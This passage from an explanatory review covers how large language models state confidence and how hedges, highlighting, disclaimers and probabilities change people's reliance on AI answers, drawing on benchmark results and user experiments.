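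The same problem can affect what a model writes. The team asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, both with conclusions described as "probable". One study blamed climate change on human activity, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. The other linked vaccines to autism, and ChatGPT wrote "suggests possible link". Neither headline accurately reports how sure the researchers were, though the second may be better science. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may separate the two kinds of confidence better.

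### Stated confidence in newer models

Measurements from 2026 show large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score .1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored .103, close to the .105 of the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored .367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Despite its low score, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

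In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 11 models from 2025 or earlier stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one task, they had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. On average, the models gave their guess a 34% chance of being within one year of the truth, when the real chance was about 10%. They gave it an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the question got easier, but not by enough. Models designed to reason step by step were better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of .037, compared with .150 for the others.

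Some newer models are still very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for almost all its answers. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread over more of the scale.

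Models have at least become more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the confidence models stated with their verdicts on whether texts were faithful to their sources. The two matched more closely in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong.

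Models can also give useful forecasts about problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 after an audit and asked it to settle the other 87. Its estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUC of .714, well above the .5 expected by chance. The test was demanding because the model had already left out the problems it rated least promising.

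## What hedging does to reliance, and what follows for deployment

Reliance means acting on an answer, which people can do even when they doubt it. The Irvine participants estimated how likely an answer was to be right, and matched wording improved those estimates but not the answers they chose themselves. A hedge can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong answers) while increasing underreliance (rejecting right ones), so researchers have to measure both.

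### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong.

One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. Two groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that…") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

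| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the evidence that the first person works better is weak.

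Overreliance fell but remained common. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges answered correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI answers. The AI was wrong half the time by design, which makes the comparison unfavorable to the AI. With a more accurate system, people might well do better with its answers than without them.

Accuracy rose in this study but not in the Irvine experiments, probably because these participants could look things up. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The first-person hedges also had a drawback for the developer, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system. Their average rating was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges.

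### When a hedge costs more than it saves

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Impersonal hedges raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the answer was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on wrong answers and lowered it by three or four percentage points on right ones. Hedging therefore seems to make people reject some correct answers, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

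When a wrong answer had no hedge, the first-person group also did better than the group that saw no hedges at all (43.6% against 33.0%). Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when a hedge is worth adding. Let $g$ be the gain in accuracy from hedging a wrong answer, $l$ the loss from hedging a right one, and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. A hedge raises expected accuracy if

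$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

For the impersonal hedges, $g$ is 15.2 points and $l$ is 11.7, so a hedge helps if the answer has less than a 57% chance of being right. For first-person hedges the limit is roughly 70%. If a model were right 90% of the time and hedged every answer impersonally, its users' accuracy would fall by about nine points. This assumes that hedges would have the same effects with a better model, and that rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. With a drug dose, for example, the harms can be very different.

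The more accurate a model is, the more harm indiscriminate hedging does. A developer therefore needs to reserve hedges for the answers most likely to be wrong, and models don't do this well unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of only .56. Some of the questions were unclear about what they referred to, and only 27 of the models' 471 attempts to answer these noted the missing context or stated an assumption about it.

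### Highlights, disclaimers and probabilities

Highlighting the uncertain words in a long answer might show readers which parts to doubt, but the results so far are mixed.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate by eye the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with red highlighting on words GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. A second saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to check the advice. A third got hints instead of an explicit answer, and a fourth got the advice unchanged.

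On the LSAT questions, people who saw unchanged advice relied on their own judgment in 44% of the cases where the advice was bad. Highlighting raised this to 62%. It also reduced how often they followed good advice, from 66% to 52%, though this drop was not significant. In the jar task, there was a significant drop, from 47% to 30%, in the share of people who adopted good advice almost completely.

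The disclaimer did better on the LSAT questions, where people who saw it followed good advice 71% of the time and resisted bad advice 56% of the time. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people followed both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with unchanged advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer. This was the only significant improvement in the ratio among many comparisons (p = .04), and it did not recur in the jar task. None of the changes to the advice significantly improved people's final accuracy.

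Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that highlighting uncertainty can increase reliance on an AI rather than reduce it. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini and showed the model's uncertainty about the whole response, each reasoning step or each word. Word-level highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, and step-level scores made them less likely to check other sources. No version reliably improved accuracy.

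One possible explanation is that readers take unhighlighted words as confirmed. A word's probability measures how predictable the word is in that place, not whether the claim is true, so a false statement in predictable language would have little or no highlighting.

A developer could also show the probabilities themselves. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared them with fluent explanations. In one experiment, 100 university students solved ten visual pattern puzzles, and those with AI support saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones. The 20 students who saw an LLM's explanations rejected a wrong prediction and found the correct solution 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the 20 who saw a probability for every answer option.

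The differences between the four types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialized puzzle-solving network produced the probabilities, so the two differed in source as well as presentation.

When 80 other students answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, explanations worked better than probabilities. Students who saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the wrong predictions, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 47.0%. ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, so the probabilities did little to help students spot errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations also suit verbal logic better than visual puzzles.

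### Why discrimination can matter more than accuracy

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much an adviser's discrimination affects people's decisions. They showed 110 people three-second animations of colored dots and asked which of four colors was most common. After answering, participants saw a prediction and a confidence score from a simulated AI adviser and could change their answer. They then saw the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five advisers:

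| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | .50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | .76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | .89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | .99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | .99 | 57% | 78% |

The last adviser was no more accurate than the participants, but it helped them significantly more than the first three advisers did. To see how this is possible, suppose that a person and an adviser are each right 55% of the time, and that the adviser's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The person can accept the 55% of answers that are right and use their own judgment for the other 45%. They will get 55% of those right, which adds about 25 points and brings the total to about 80%.

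Li and Steyvers derived a general formula for a person who follows the adviser whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. If the person's accuracy is $c$ and the adviser's is $\theta$, their combined accuracy is

$$P = c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)-\mathrm{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here $d$ measures the gap between the adviser's confidence scores for right and wrong answers, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mathrm{logit}(x)$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The AUC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. The person overrides a share $\Phi(r)$ of the adviser's right answers and a share $\Phi(r+d)$ of its wrong answers.

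With $c$ and $\theta$ both at .55 and an AUC of .99, the person overrides 5% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The formula gives a combined accuracy of 77%, close to the 78% that participants achieved with this adviser.

LLMs may offer much smaller gains. The three models in the Irvine experiments had AUCs between .75 and .78, and final accuracy was only two points higher with the adviser whose AUC was .76 than with the adviser whose confidence was uninformative. The participants also saw numerical scores and learned after every round whether the adviser had been right, so they could work out what the scores meant.

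Discrimination also matters little if the person's own accuracy is very low, which fits the unchanged accuracy of the Irvine participants' own answers.

### What people take confidence to mean

Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they have to interpret its stated confidence without feedback. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users about how they do this. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or based on its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way has less reason to check the answer themselves.

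The researchers then showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but small.

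Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. After that, correctness had a very large effect on their trust, while the type of indicator had no significant effect. The level of confidence still affected how much their trust changed. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell especially far after a confident wrong answer, and suggest that developers should err on the side of caution. But people shown high confidence had also rated the chatbot more favorably at first, so their trust could fall further. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot and did not test whether people acted on the advice.

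In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways users checked its answers, so few would probably see a rating they had to ask for.

### Recommendations and press coverage

When UC Irvine announced the team's results, Steyvers recommended wording that better reflects model confidence and called for more research on how explanations affect users. The university also emphasized the length of explanations, because longer ones had raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. This gives developers a reason to leave unnecessary detail out of explanations, particularly when model confidence is low.

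The reliance studies give reason to test confidence-matched wording, but not to treat it as a finished remedy. Kim and colleagues advise developers to test their phrasing with users before release, and regulators to avoid blanket requirements until there is more research. Steyvers and Peters point to training that aligns the confidence a model expresses with the confidence readers perceive. They are particularly concerned about non-experts, who are worse at judging how much others know about a subject. They expect the problem to grow as more non-experts use LLMs for difficult tasks.

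The team did not train any models for these experiments, and its work on training came later, but press coverage made the intervention sound more complete. According to UC Irvine, Steyvers said that LLMs "can be trained" to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, and Tech Xplore's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) repeated this a day later.

In Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (September 2025), Steyvers called OpenAI's progress "small steps that are good" but far from enough, and said "It's not frequent enough that GPT says 'I don't know'." Declining to answer goes further than hedging, because the user gets no answer to rely on. Declining makes sense for citations, where a made-up reference is usually worse than none, but less so when an uncertain guess would still be useful.

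Smyth and Steyvers are still studying how people and AI make decisions together. In November 2025, UC Irvine announced a four-year, $900,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, with Smyth as the lead investigator. Discussing the new project in UC Irvine's *Padhraic Smyth Receives $900K NSF Grant for Improving Human-AI Decision-Making*, Smyth said there had been far less research on systems that "complement (rather than replace) human expertise" than on what AI can do autonomously, and spoke of AI that respects human goals such as fairness and "preserving a sense of personal control". The project will include behavioral studies of question answering, image classification, visual tracking and simulated navigation, as well as methods for assessing how people's and AI's abilities change over time.
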